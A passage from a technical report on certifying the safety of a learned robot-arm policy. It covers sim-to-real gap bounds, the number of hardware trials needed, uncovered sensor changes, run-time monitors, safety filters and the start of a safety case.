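With a simulated limit of 0.001 and a distance of 0.02, the limit for the real arm is 0.021, or 21 failures per 1,000 episodes. Nearly all of that limit comes from the distance, so running more simulated episodes would barely lower it. The builders could prove the same 2.1% limit without a simulator by running 142 episodes on the real arm without a failure, which would take about 47 minutes.

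To meet their target, they could allow 0.0005 for simulated failures and 0.0005 for the gap. But small differences at each step add up over an episode, so *RECREG* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, divides the permitted distance by the number of steps. For a 400-step episode, this leaves 0.00000125 per step. Real arms are unlikely to stay within this limit because, as the section on training noted, even slightly different movements can be at the maximum distance of 1.

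Vincent and colleagues use a less demanding measure. For a yes-or-no outcome, they assume that the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most α, and add α to the simulated bound. They concede that choosing α "may be challenging". Calculating it requires the real failure rate, which is what the builders are trying to bound.

A few hardware trials cannot establish the size of the gap on their own. Suppose the real arm behaves exactly like the simulated one, except that in a fraction p of episodes something missing from the simulator sends the gripper into the zone. The probability that the builders see nothing unusual in n hardware episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. A method that works with any simulator, however wrong, therefore cannot report a limit below p until this probability falls to 5%. For p = 0.001, that takes 2,995 hardware episodes, the same number as with no simulator. A simulator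 can reduce this number only if the builders assume something about how it can be wrong.

### Widening the safety margin by the measured error

One way to carry the bound over is to assume that the real arm stays close to the simulated one. If the two paths never differ by more than 2 centimetres, and the simulated gripper stays at least 2 centimetres outside the forbidden zone, the real gripper cannot enter it. *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers* (Ghosh, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) describes this method and explains that it is often too cautious, because the margin has to cover the largest difference in any run, including runs in which the real robot strays away from the zone. The paper proposes counting only runs in which the real robot breaks its safety requirement, and measuring how far the simulated path was from the forbidden zone in those runs.

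Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measure the error one step at a time. They put the robot in a random state, give it a random command and record how far the next state is from the model's prediction. After N independent measurements, they take the largest error, Λ, as the gap. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, the error in a new measurement made the same way is at most Λ with probability at least 1 − ε.

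They then added a random disturbance of size up to Λ to every step of the model and tested the controller on this enlarged model. They did this for two robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. One was a small wheeled robot in the Robotarium, a shared laboratory at Georgia Tech, and the other was a four-legged robot.

| | Wheeled robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| One-step measurements on hardware | 600 | 100 |
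| Share of one-step errors within Λ, at 95% confidence | At least 99.5% | At least 97% |
| Success on the enlarged model, at 95% confidence | At least 99% | At least 99% |
| Hardware runs after verification | 40, all successful | 10, all successful |

On their own, 40 successes show only that the failure rate is below 7.2%, and ten successes show only that it is below 26%. The method would give a much lower limit if the enlarged model were known to cover the real robot for an entire run, but the guarantee on Λ covers only one step. The simulated runs lasted up to 200 steps. If one-step errors are independent and 99.5% of them are within Λ, the chance that all 200 are within Λ is only 37%. For the four-legged robot, where 97% are within Λ, the chance is 0.2%. As with the perception contracts in the previous section, the bench arm's builders would need about 1.2 million measurements to cover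 whole episodes, the number of steps in 2,995 full episodes.

Another weakness is that the added disturbance is random at every step, so it partly cancels out, like the per-step sensor noise in the earlier error model. A real robot that always pulls slightly to the left could therefore do much worse than the enlarged model, even though every one-step error is within Λ. The set propagation in the previous section would avoid this problem because it covers every sequence of disturbances.

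The wheeled robot's large Λ may have compensated for some of this. Λ was 0.198, in units that mix metres and radians, or about twice the largest movement the robot could be commanded to make in one step.

Akella and colleagues read the robots' states directly, so they measured the gap in the dynamics but not in any camera a policy might rely on. However, the builders can reuse the measurements when they change the policy, provided the new policy stays within the sampled range of states and commands.

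The same group compared whole runs in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022). They gave each run of a walking robot a score that was positive if the robot's speed stayed within set limits and negative otherwise. An optimiser searched for the commanded speed with the lowest average score in simulation and for the speed at which simulated and real scores differed most. Subtracting the largest difference from the lowest simulated average gives a lower limit on the real robot's average score.

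In the laboratory, the worst simulated score was 0.014, a narrow pass. Simulated and real scores differed by at most 0.105, so the lower limit for the real robot was −0.091. Its worst run scored −0.045, which was above the limit but still a failure that simulation alone had not predicted. The paper attributes this failure to the battery losing voltage. On a ramp, the largest difference rose to 0.127, so a difference measured in one place may be too small for another.

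For the bench arm, the score could be the gripper's distance from the zone. Because whole runs include the policy's reaction to its sensors, the gap between simulation and the real robot would include sensor errors as well as errors in the dynamics. But the tests on the walking robot varied the ground and the speed, not the sensors. The lower limit also applies to the average score, so individual runs can fall below it.

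### A gap that varies with state and command

A single worst-case number can be wasteful if the simulator is accurate in most situations and poor in a few. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, replace it with a function γ of the state x and the command u. For each state variable, γ limits the difference between the next value in a simple mathematical model and the average next value in a detailed, random simulator:

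|average of f_detailed(x, u) − f_simple(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u).

A controller designed for the simple model with disturbances of up to γ should then also work in the detailed simulator. The method assumes a finite list of commands, a known limit on the variance of the next state, and known limits on how quickly the functions change between sampled states. It guarantees that the average path meets the requirement.

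They tested the method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. A controller based on their earlier gap function, which ignored randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs in the detailed simulator. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs, and its formal guarantee was 95.95% for the average path. For a simulated pendulum, the guarantee was 93.8%.

The guarantee provides little assurance against rare failures. If the bench arm's gripper enters the zone in 5% of episodes and stays well clear in the others, its average path is still outside the zone. The certified gap in position was also large, at about 0.112 per step, 11 times the furthest the TurtleBot could be commanded to move in that time.

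The method also needs far more data than a physical robot could supply. It uses 1,000 runs for every combination of a sampled state and one of 441 commands. At the stated spacing, covering the TurtleBot's states would take at least 4.9 million sampled states and therefore about two trillion runs. That number is hard to reconcile with the 8.7 hours that Sangeerth and colleagues report for data collection.

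Despite the paper's title, neither test involved a physical robot. The detailed simulators, Gazebo and PyBullet, took the place of the real robot, and the controllers received the state instead of camera images. The results therefore describe a difference in dynamics between two computer models. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measurements on real robots to future work.

### Correcting simulated results with paired trials

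Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, accept that the simulator is wrong and estimate its average error. Their method, SureSim, runs n trials on the real robot and repeats each one in simulation with the same object and starting position. It then runs N further trials in simulation only. With Y for a real score and F for a simulated one, the simplest version of the estimate is

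average of (Y − F) over the n pairs + average of F over the N further trials.

The first term corrects the second for the simulator's average error, so the estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor. In one experiment, the average score was 0.246 in the real trials, 0.188 in the simulations paired with them and 0.174 in the further simulations. The estimate is therefore 0.246 − 0.188 + 0.174 = 0.232. SureSim gives this estimate a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials.

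The simulator helps only when it predicts which trials will go well. In that case, Y − F varies less than Y, so fewer real trials are enough to estimate the average of Y − F. The table gives the variances from three experiments in which a Franka arm picked up objects. Each experiment used 60 paired trials and hundreds or thousands of additional simulations.

| Policy and starting positions | Average real score | Variance of Y | Variance of Y − F | Hardware trials saved |
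|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.246 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.825 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.983 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the diffusion policy, 700 further simulations reduced the width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.160. In the last row, the policy nearly always succeeded and the simulator could not predict the rare failures, so subtracting the simulator's scores only added noise.

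The bench arm would be in the same position, because its policy should almost never enter the zone. Even if simulation and reality agreed in all 60 pairs, they could still disagree in up to 4.9% of new episodes, at 95% confidence. Lowering that figure to 0.05%, half the builders' target, would take 5,990 matching pairs, twice as many hardware episodes as a direct test needs.

Both policies in these experiments received images from a wrist camera and a fixed camera, so the measured error includes differences between real and rendered images. However, Badithela and colleagues copied the real cameras' calibration into the simulator and did not test the effect of moving the cameras. To cover the sensor range Ξ, the bench arm's builders would have to draw a new sensor setting for every pair and apply it to both arms.

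Other methods do not require matching trials. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses a collection of simulators to bet on each real outcome before it is known. For every candidate failure rate, the method keeps a running total that tends to grow if the candidate is wrong, and it rejects the candidate when the total reaches 20 times its starting value. Only real outcomes change the total, so bad simulators make the interval wider but not invalid. The intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of the other methods tested, and 32% narrower with 30 or fewer trials.

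This approach also needs at least 2,995 episodes. After an episode without a failure, the largest permitted bet multiplies the total for a candidate rate p by 1/(1 − p). For p = 0.001, the total takes at least 2,995 such episodes to reach 20.

If an older policy already runs safely on the arm, the builders may be able to use recordings of it to test its replacement, without running the new policy on hardware. Tangri and Calliess (2026) do this in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, giving more weight to episodes whose commands the new policy is more likely to choose. Both policies must choose their commands partly at random, with known probabilities. If the recordings include the real sensors' readings, the test covers those sensors as they were when the recordings were made.

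The weights multiply from step to step, so the method needs many recordings when episodes are long. If the new policy can be up to 1% more likely than the old one to choose each command, the weight can reach 54 over 400 steps. The builders would then need about 160,000 failure-free recordings to prove their limit. Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three benchmarks in which one simulator represented the real world.

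### Measuring the sensor part of the gap

None of these experiments deliberately turned a camera or offset an encoder, so they do not show whether a simulator reproduces the effect of such changes accurately. The builders can test this separately from the dynamics. To test the dynamics, they can replay the real arm's commands in the simulator without feedback and measure how far the simulated path diverges from the real one. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, describes this test, which uses neither the policy nor the camera.

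For the camera, the builders can do the reverse and hold the arm still while they change the sensor. They put the camera on a mount with an angle scale and place the arm and parts at measured positions. They take photographs at the installed angle ξ₀ and at known angles ξ on either side, and render the same scenes in the simulator. They then feed every picture to the policy and compare the resulting changes in its commands:

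D(ξ) = [π(real picture at ξ) − π(real picture at ξ₀)] − [π(simulated picture at ξ) − π(simulated picture at ξ₀)].

If D is close to zero, the simulator reproduces the effect of turning the camera. A constant difference between photographs and rendered pictures cancels out of D, so the builders should also compare the two commands at ξ₀.

Comparing commands is more informative than comparing pixels, because a rendered picture never matches a photograph exactly and many of the differences do not affect the policy. Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, do something similar for camera simulators of lunar terrain. They pair real and synthetic pictures of rocks and compare how well a detector does on each. *Quantifying the Sim2real Gap for GPS and IMU Sensors* (2024) likewise evaluates simulated position and motion sensors by their effect on a robot's task instead of by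 their raw signals.

A comparison like this can expose simple modelling mistakes. Suppose the lens sits 5 centimetres in front of the post's axis. Turning the post by 3 degrees also moves the lens sideways by 2.6 millimetres. A simulator that rotates the camera about its lens leaves out this shift. The builders' simulator also brightens a picture by multiplying its pixel values, but a real camera may brighten it by keeping the shutter open longer. If the exposure time rises from 10 to 14 milliseconds, a gripper moving at half a metre per second blurs over 7 millimetres instead of 5. The builders would miss this extra blur if they photographed only a stationary arm.

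Encoder bias and delay are easier to test, because software can reproduce them on the real arm. The builders can add a constant to a joint reading before it reaches either the policy or the low-level controller, or delay each camera image by a known time. They can then run whole episodes with the fault present and no simulated sensor. These faults physically misplace the gripper, so nobody should be near the arm during the tests.

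For a policy that first estimates positions, the proof covers the real arm only if the real camera's error can't exceed the simulated one by more than 6 millimetres. That is the clearance left in the previous section's hand calculation, where yaw was limited to 2.5 degrees and the estimate could be off by 5.4 centimetres. The builders also need an assumption about the angles between their measurements. If they measure every half degree, and the difference between the real and simulated errors changes by at most 4 millimetres per degree, that difference can be at most 1 millimetre larger between two measured angles than at the nearer one.

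Still images do not show how errors build up in the closed loop, so the builders also need paired episodes with the same sensor change in simulation and on the real robot. These tests could follow the example of *REALM* (2025), a benchmark for robot arms. *REALM* compared nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated episodes, covering three policies, seven tasks and five kinds of change, and found that real and simulated performance were closely correlated.

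A high correlation between simulated and real success rates helps in comparing policies, but it does not limit the gap between those rates. If every policy fails five percentage points more often on the real robot than in simulation, the correlation is still perfect. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 on general manipulation tasks. On one of them, the policy succeeded in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, and in one simulated run it needed ten attempts to pick up a spoon. The extra attempts would not reduce its success score, but each could take the gripper near a keep-out zone.

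### How many hardware trials a direct claim needs

The alternative to all these methods is to test the finished policy on the real arm. The table gives the number of failure-free episodes needed at 95% confidence. The last column includes 40 seconds after each 20-second episode to put the parts back.

| Limit on the failure rate | Hardware episodes | Time without resets | Time with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
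| 5% | 59 | 20 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1% | 299 | 1.7 hours | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 17 hours | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 7 days | 3 weeks |

A direct test of the builders' 0.1% target is feasible and would take about two days of continuous running for each new version of the policy.

If the testers leave the camera and encoders alone, the bound applies only to that arm as installed. To support the original claim about the whole range Ξ, they have to draw new sensor settings from it before every episode. Software can set the encoder bias and the delay, but the camera needs a motorised mount and adjustable exposure.

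Even if the final claim rests on hardware episodes, testing in simulation first can keep the builders from wasting them. A policy that fails in 1% of episodes has almost no chance of completing 2,995 without a failure, and a roughly accurate simulator will usually reveal the problem within a few hundred episodes, without risking injury to anyone.

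## Sensor changes the bound leaves uncovered, and how to detect them

If the real bench arm completes its 2,995 test episodes without a failure, the bound covers five sensor properties, drawn independently and uniformly from their ranges and held constant throughout each episode. It does not cover a camera that somebody knocks by 8 degrees, or one that slips halfway through a movement. The builders need a way to detect such changes and stop the arm before the gripper reaches the keep-out zone.

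### Why a change escapes the bound

The table groups uncovered changes by why the bound does not apply. The cases are invented and use the same distances and speeds as before.

| Reason | Case on the bench arm | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The value is outside its range | A knock turns the camera by 8° | Objects appear 14 cm to one side |
| The values are in range but occur in an untested combination | Heat pushes all six encoder biases close to their upper limits | Joint errors that usually partly cancel add up |
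| The timing differs | The camera slips from +3° to −3° during an episode | Apparent positions jump by 10.5 cm |
| The simulator leaves out the effect | The camera reads its rows one after another over 20 ms (a rolling shutter) | The gripper moves 1 cm between the top and bottom rows |
| The sensor fails | The camera repeats one picture for 120 ms | The gripper travels 6 cm, its whole clearance |
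| The sensor or its firmware is different | A replacement lens magnifies the picture by 5% | An object 40 cm from the centre appears 2 cm further out |
| Somebody interferes | A visitor tapes a photograph of the fixture beside the real one | The arm may aim for the photograph |

Untested combinations are easy to overlook because every reading looks normal on its own. When the builders draw the six encoder biases independently, all six land in the top tenth of their ranges with probability one in a million. The 2,995 test episodes have a 0.3% chance of including such a case, but a hot workshop might produce it every afternoon. The density-ratio correction from the section on testing would multiply the failure limit by a million, making it too large to rule out any failure rate.

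A firmware update can have a similar effect across a fleet by changing the automatic exposure or lens correction on every arm overnight. The average over many differently set sensors then no longer describes the fleet. The average also doesn't protect against deliberate interference, because someone who can switch the camera to one of the policy's few bad settings can make the policy fail every time.

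Effects missing from the simulator include glare, dirt and multipath. Multipath affects depth cameras that time reflected light, making an object seem further away when light bounces off a shiny surface on its way back. Similar image problems can stop a robot from working almost entirely. In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a real arm on two placing tasks. Blurring the images in software cut its success rate from 100% to at most 10%, as did dimming the lights and adding noise. When software repaired each image before it reached the policy, the success rate recovered to between 75% and 95%, over 20 trials per task and condition.

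The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2024 into whether Tesla's driver-assistance software fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance and to warn the driver. The agency's summary lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. CleanTechnica's *NHTSA Elevates Tesla FSD Probe To Engineering Analysis* (2026) quotes the agency's concern about "glare and airborne obscurants". NHTSA was still collecting information in July 2026, according to its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The suspected fault is in the system that should detect the degraded view, so adding a monitor does not guarantee that degradation will be detected.

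### Changes in the middle of a task

Most robustness tests, including LIBERO-Plus, set the camera before the episode starts and leave it there. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changed the scene while the robot was working, and ran 8,000 pairs of simulated episodes for each of 14 policies. Eight of the policies, including π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, map images and an instruction to commands. Another five also learn to predict how the scene will develop, and one combines the two approaches.

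Both episodes in a pair follow the same commands until the robot's hand comes close to the relevant object. One scene then changes and stays changed, while the other continues as before, so the difference in success comes from the change. Two of the eight kinds of change affect the sensors. One shifts the camera, and the other adds image noise and blacks out part of the picture. The other six move objects, add clutter or obstacles, or alter the lighting and colours.

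Averaged over all eight kinds, the changes reduced success rates by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points, depending on the policy. Image noise reduced them by 17 to 68 points, and Fast-WAM fell from 43.4% to 0.3%. The camera shift reduced X-VLA's success rate by 56 points but did not measurably reduce HiMem-WAM's.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the same camera shift to three policies from the start of the episode. The table shows percentage success rates over 1,000 cases.

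| Policy | Camera not moved | Moved from the start | Moved mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| π0.5 | 79.5 | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5 | 68.8 | 72.6 |

On average, a mid-task shift lowered success rates less than the same shift from the start, probably because the robot had already made progress with the original view. With a quarter of the shift, X-VLA also did better when the camera was moved mid-task, succeeding in 51.7% of cases, compared with 36.0% when it was moved from the start.

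These averages do not make a test with fixed cameras a safe substitute for one with moving cameras. In 1,127 cases, a policy succeeded both with the original camera and with the camera moved from the start. In 84 of them, or 7.5%, it failed when the camera moved mid-task. A bound of 1 in 1,000 for constant settings could therefore be far too low for settings that jump. (Zhang and colleagues measured task success in simulation, not safety, so their results do not show how often a robot would enter a keep-out zone.)

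Commands chosen before the change are one cause of failure. Many policies issue several commands for each picture, and with six of those tested, the robot executed an average of 2.0 to 7.5 old commands between the change and the next picture. The bench arm executes 20 commands per second and moves at half a metre per second, so its gripper travels 19 centimetres in 7.5 commands. More frequent pictures did not solve the problem. X-VLA's success rate after a change was 39.2% with one picture every 16 commands and 10.8% with one every two. In 13 of the 84 cases above, the robot executed no old commands.

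A policy with memory can estimate its camera's offset early in the episode and correct for it, as the section on training described. If the camera then slips from +3 to −3 degrees, the policy corrects for the wrong offset, and its error can be 10.5 centimetres, twice what either angle would cause without any correction. Fang and colleagues found a related effect with image corruptions such as rain, blur and low light. When the type of corruption changed every five control steps on average, all the existing methods they compared did worse than with one fixed corruption. The score of a method that adapts while it runs fell by 16%.

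Slow drift is less of a problem within an episode. If a warming bracket turns the camera by half a degree per hour, the angle changes by only 0.003 degrees in 20 seconds, so the assumption of a constant setting is nearly true. But after six hours the camera has turned by 3 degrees and is about to leave its range, with no sudden change that anyone might notice.

### A certified controller outside its conditions

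Performance just outside the certified conditions can be anything from normal to disastrous. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026). Their learned policy picks one of 81 conventional controllers every tenth of a second, rather than commanding the motors directly. All 81 share a Lyapunov function, a measure of the drone's deviation that each controller reduces at the edge of a safe set. No sequence of choices can therefore take the drone out of that set, however poorly the policy is trained.

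This proof assumes an ideal model with no delay. For comparison, Tsai and colleagues trained a second policy on 81 other controllers, each stable on its own, for which the same calculation found no shared function. Both policies kept the drone within its physical safety limits in every run with no disturbance, with sensor noise, and with a wind of 2 metres per second. When the sensor readings arrived 60 milliseconds late, the policy trained on the certified controllers stayed safe in all 200 runs, while the other stayed safe in only 2%. At 100 milliseconds, neither policy stayed safe in any run.

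The certificate does not cover delay, so it predicted none of these results. Certification may not even explain the difference at 60 milliseconds, because the uncertified set included faster controllers, which generally tolerate less delay. How quickly safety disappeared as delay increased matters more for the bench arm. A test up to 60 milliseconds, the arm's own limit, could show no failures even if every episode at 100 milliseconds fails.

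At 60 milliseconds, the policy with the uncertified controllers still reached its destination on time in 81.5% of runs, but broke the safety limits in 98%.

### When two states look the same

For some sensor changes, better training cannot help because the readings no longer contain the information the policy needs. Suppose the bench arm's fixture can sit in a left or a right slot, and the keep-out zone is whichever slot is empty. In state s₁ the fixture is on the left, so reaching right is dangerous. In state s₂ it is on the right, so reaching left is dangerous. Glare then turns both slots white, and under this sensor setting

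g(s₁, ξ) = g(s₂, ξ).

The policy receives the same picture in both states, so it responds with the same probabilities. If it reaches left with probability q and right otherwise, it enters the zone with probability 1 − q in s₁ and q in s₂. These add up to 1, so in at least one of the states the arm fails half the time or more. Training on more pictures with this glare or changing the network can only move failures from one state to the other.

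Less severe glare may leave traces of the fixture in the pictures. If d is the total variation distance between the distributions of pictures from the two states, the two failure probabilities add up to at least 1 − d. For both to be at most 0.001, d must be at least 0.998, so the pictures from the two states must be almost perfectly distinguishable.

A policy with memory can do better if the fixture was visible before the glare began. For such a policy, the argument applies only when the whole history of readings is the same in both states. The argument also covers pairs that differ in their sensor settings, such as the opposite encoder biases in the section on training, which produced identical readings after identical commands.

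Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, give a general version. They define a measure of how much task-relevant information a sensor provides, and prove that it sets an upper limit on the expected reward of any policy for a one-step decision. They then extend the limit to longer tasks by working backwards from the last step. Their examples include catching a falling object and avoiding obstacles with a noisy depth sensor. For the bench arm, such a calculation could show, before anyone trains a policy, that a performance target is unachievable with a given sensor.

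The two-state argument assumes that the arm has to reach for one of the slots. If it can stop instead, it can be safe in both states, though it places no parts. Randomised training can teach a policy to stop only if the reward makes stopping worthwhile. With the earlier reward of 1 point for a placed part and −10 for entering the zone, suppose the fixture is on the left in 95% of the glare episodes. Reaching left scores 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 points on average and stopping scores 0, so training favours a policy that enters the zone in 5% of these episodes. Stopping scores higher only when the chance of entering is above 1 in 11. The builders need a larger penalty or a separate safety mechanism to make the arm stop more readily, and another sensor, such as a switch in each slot, to make it work despite the glare.

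### Holding out a whole family of changes

Before installation, the builders can estimate how well the policy handles changes they did not think of. To do this, they leave one family of changes out of training, such as all exposure changes, and test the policy on that family. Testing on new random values from a family used in training would show only how well the policy handles familiar kinds of change.

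Fang and colleagues trained their picture-repairing software on seven kinds of corruption and tested it on six others. The robots kept between 70% and 97% of their score with clean pictures. This wide range suggests that success on one unfamiliar kind of corruption is weak evidence of success on another.

The bench arm's builders could repeat the test five times, leaving a different sensor property out of training each time. If the gripper enters the zone far more often when one of the omitted properties changes, they know the policy depends on having trained on that property. But five results do not give a failure rate for unforeseen changes, because the five properties are not a random sample of everything that can go wrong. And once the builders add a property that caused failures to the training data, they need a different one for the next test.

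### Checking the sensors directly

A calibration check compares a sensor's reading with a value the builders already know. They could fix a printed marker to the bench and have software measure its position in the picture before each episode. With 640 pixels across a 60-degree view, one degree of camera yaw moves the marker by about 10 pixels, so locating it to within a pixel reveals a turn of about a tenth of a degree. Several markers at different distances also reveal a shifted camera or a lens with the wrong magnification. To check the encoders, the arm can move to a reference pose, as the Maniformer team recommends. To measure delay, the control computer can switch on a small lamp in the camera's view and time how long the light takes to appear in a picture.

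These checks give few false alarms because the expected result is precise, although a part left on top of a marker will cause one. They can't detect a change until the next check. If the builders check once an hour and the arm works without a break, a knock at a random moment goes unnoticed for 90 episodes on average. If they check before every episode, it goes unnoticed only until the current episode ends.

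The camera and the encoders both give the gripper's position, so software can compare them continuously and raise an alarm when they disagree. Errors within the permitted ranges can account for 5.2 centimetres of disagreement from camera yaw, 1 from camera position and 0.7 from a biased base joint. A threshold of 6.9 centimetres, the sum of these, therefore gives no false alarms from these causes. It always catches a camera turned by more than about 5 degrees, but may miss one turned by between 3 and 5 degrees. The comparison works best when the arm is still, because a 60-millisecond delay can add as much as 3 centimetres to the disagreement while the gripper is moving.

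Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. A third sensor allows a vote, provided the sensors don't fail together. Suppose each of two cameras gives a dangerously wrong position in 1 in 1,000 episodes. If the faults are independent, both are wrong once in a million episodes. If 5% of the faults affect both cameras, because they share a post, a firmware version or a patch of glare, both are wrong about once in 20,000 episodes. If both also make the same error, comparing them won't detect it.

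### Run-time monitors and their false alarms

Simple checks can detect some faults. Pixel noise makes two consecutive pictures from a working camera differ, so an exact repeat almost certainly means that the camera has frozen. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a hand-written check that estimates image noise and looks for black rectangles. After the noise began, the check flagged every set of pictures X-VLA received. In runs without the change, it flagged 1.4% of sets, though some of those runs may have had poor pictures anyway. After the change, repairing the flagged pictures raised the success rate from 40.7% to 47.7%. However, checking and repairing the pictures from two cameras took 49 milliseconds on average, which is most of the bench arm's delay limit.

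Checks like this find only the faults their designers anticipated. A more general monitor scores how unusual the robot's images or commands are at each moment, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) uses several networks that each predict the policy's future reward. Where the networks disagree, the situation is probably unfamiliar. The paper combines this with randomisation that widens in stages, and tests the method in simulation and on a four-legged robot.

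Conformal calibration can set the threshold. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), the threshold for each task is the highest score in 19 successful runs. A new successful run has a 5% chance of exceeding it, by the ranking argument in the section on set propagation. On a bench arm that runs 180 episodes an hour, this would mean nine false alarms an hour. The 5% is an average over calibrations, and in one out of 20 calibrations the true false-alarm rate is above 14.6%.

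To reduce false alarms to one per 1,000 episodes, the builders would need 999 calibration episodes. This would raise the threshold, so the monitor would catch fewer real problems.

The conformal guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proves a limit on false alarms over a whole episode, but only when conditions are the same as in calibration. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists sensor drift among the reasons the guarantee does not strictly hold in use. A harmless change in exposure might set off the alarm in every episode, and operators would then be tempted to switch it off.

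The builders therefore have to test a monitor to find out how many failures it misses. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of dangerous episodes, they need to test it on 29 such episodes and have it catch every one. They can produce these episodes in the simulator by turning the camera 8 degrees, but the result then applies only to turned cameras, not frozen ones. *SAFECAST* (2026) finds that training and calibrating a detector on deliberately altered data improves its performance under changed conditions. The builders should still hold out a family of changes for testing the detector, as they did for the policy.

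An alarm also has to come early enough for the gripper to stop. At half a metre per second, the gripper crosses its six-centimetre clearance in 120 milliseconds. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 2.5 centimetres to stop, which leaves 3.5 centimetres, or 70 milliseconds, for the alarm. At 20 commands per second, the monitor has to react within a single control step.

### Safety filters and recovery modes

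A safety filter checks each command before the robot executes it and replaces any that would lead to a violation, without trying to recognise sensor faults. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) presents one for a four-legged robot that navigates among obstacles using LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. At every step, the filter predicts how the robot would move if it braked, and checks 20 moments of that motion against 120 measured obstacle points. In familiar layouts, the filter reduced failures from 4.9% to 0.3% of episodes. With the filter on, 38.6% of episodes still failed in the most unfamiliar simulated layout, and a real robot reached its goal in 73.3% of 30 trials in one layout and 76.7% of 30 in another.

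Cinun and Hu proved that the robot stays safe in an idealised model where the filter acts continuously and the measured points show every obstacle. Their experiments varied the obstacles but not the sensor. Their policy and filter read the same LiDAR, so if dirt stops the laser from detecting a post, the post is missing from both the policy's input and the filter's calculation.

On the bench arm, a filter that locates the gripper by camera has the same weakness. Suppose the filter starts braking when the gripper appears to be 5 centimetres from the zone. If a knock turns the camera by 8 degrees and makes the gripper appear 14 centimetres further from the zone than it is, the filter starts braking only when the gripper is already 9 centimetres inside. Until then, every distance the filter calculates looks safe.

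A filter that uses the encoders avoids this. In the original example, the zone is fixed on the bench, so the filter needs only the gripper's position, which the encoders give without a camera. The arm then stays out of the zone under any camera fault, including ones that nobody listed. The margin has to allow 2.5 centimetres for one control step, 2.5 for braking and about 1.5 for encoder errors. The total of about 6.5 centimetres is slightly more than the clearance of the arm's normal path, so a fixed margin would interrupt normal work. A margin based on the gripper's actual speed towards the zone would cause far fewer interruptions, because the gripper normally moves past the zone rather than towards it. An encoder fault outside its range remains uncovered, and would give both the filter and the low-level controller wrong positions.

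The filter's job is harder when it has to find a danger that could be anywhere. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, argues that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car cannot at once be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary and prevent accidents in a wide range of conditions. Its example is a LiDAR in falling snow. If the monitor brakes when 10% of the laser points show something close, it will brake for snowflakes on an empty road, and it can still miss a motorcycle that covers less than 10% of the view. With a 90% threshold, it will miss much more.

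In Chow and colleagues' solution, the complicated driving software selects the laser points that show a clear path. A small monitor then checks only that these points are dense enough and cover the whole lane. The sensor signs its data cryptographically, so faulty or malicious software cannot invent points. The signature does not protect against false readings from the sensor itself, and Chow and colleagues state that the safety argument still depends on trusting the sensors. On the bench arm, a signed picture of the visitor's taped-up photograph would pass the signature check.

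Once a monitor or filter has intervened, the robot needs a safe fallback. The bench arm can brake and hold its position, but a drone or a fast car cannot simply stop. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, certify a recovery controller instead of the learned policy. They calculate a region around a reference path, called a tube, from which the recovery controller provably returns the robot to that path. The learned policy can take any action inside the tube, as long as the robot switches to the recovery controller before leaving it. On a full-scale racing car in the rain, the method repeatedly brought the car back from the limit of its grip.

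Berrueta and colleagues prove that recovery tolerates some disturbance and model error, but their test for switching depends on where the robot is relative to the tube, which in practice is estimated from its sensors. If that estimate can be wrong by 5 centimetres, the builders have to shrink the tube by at least that much and switch earlier. The recovery controller also needs usable readings after the switch, so it should not depend on the sensor whose failure triggered the switch.

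## Writing the safety case

The bench arm's builders have test results, calibration checks and ways to stop the arm. They still have to connect these to one written claim so that a reviewer who did not build the arm can check every step. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common layout. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test report, establishes facts. An argument is the rule that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Builders split a large claim into sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly.

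### Claims, evidence and what would defeat them

The top claim is that the gripper enters the keep-out zone in at most 1 in 1,000 episodes under the listed operating conditions, averaged over the sensor settings of the installed arms, at 95% confidence.

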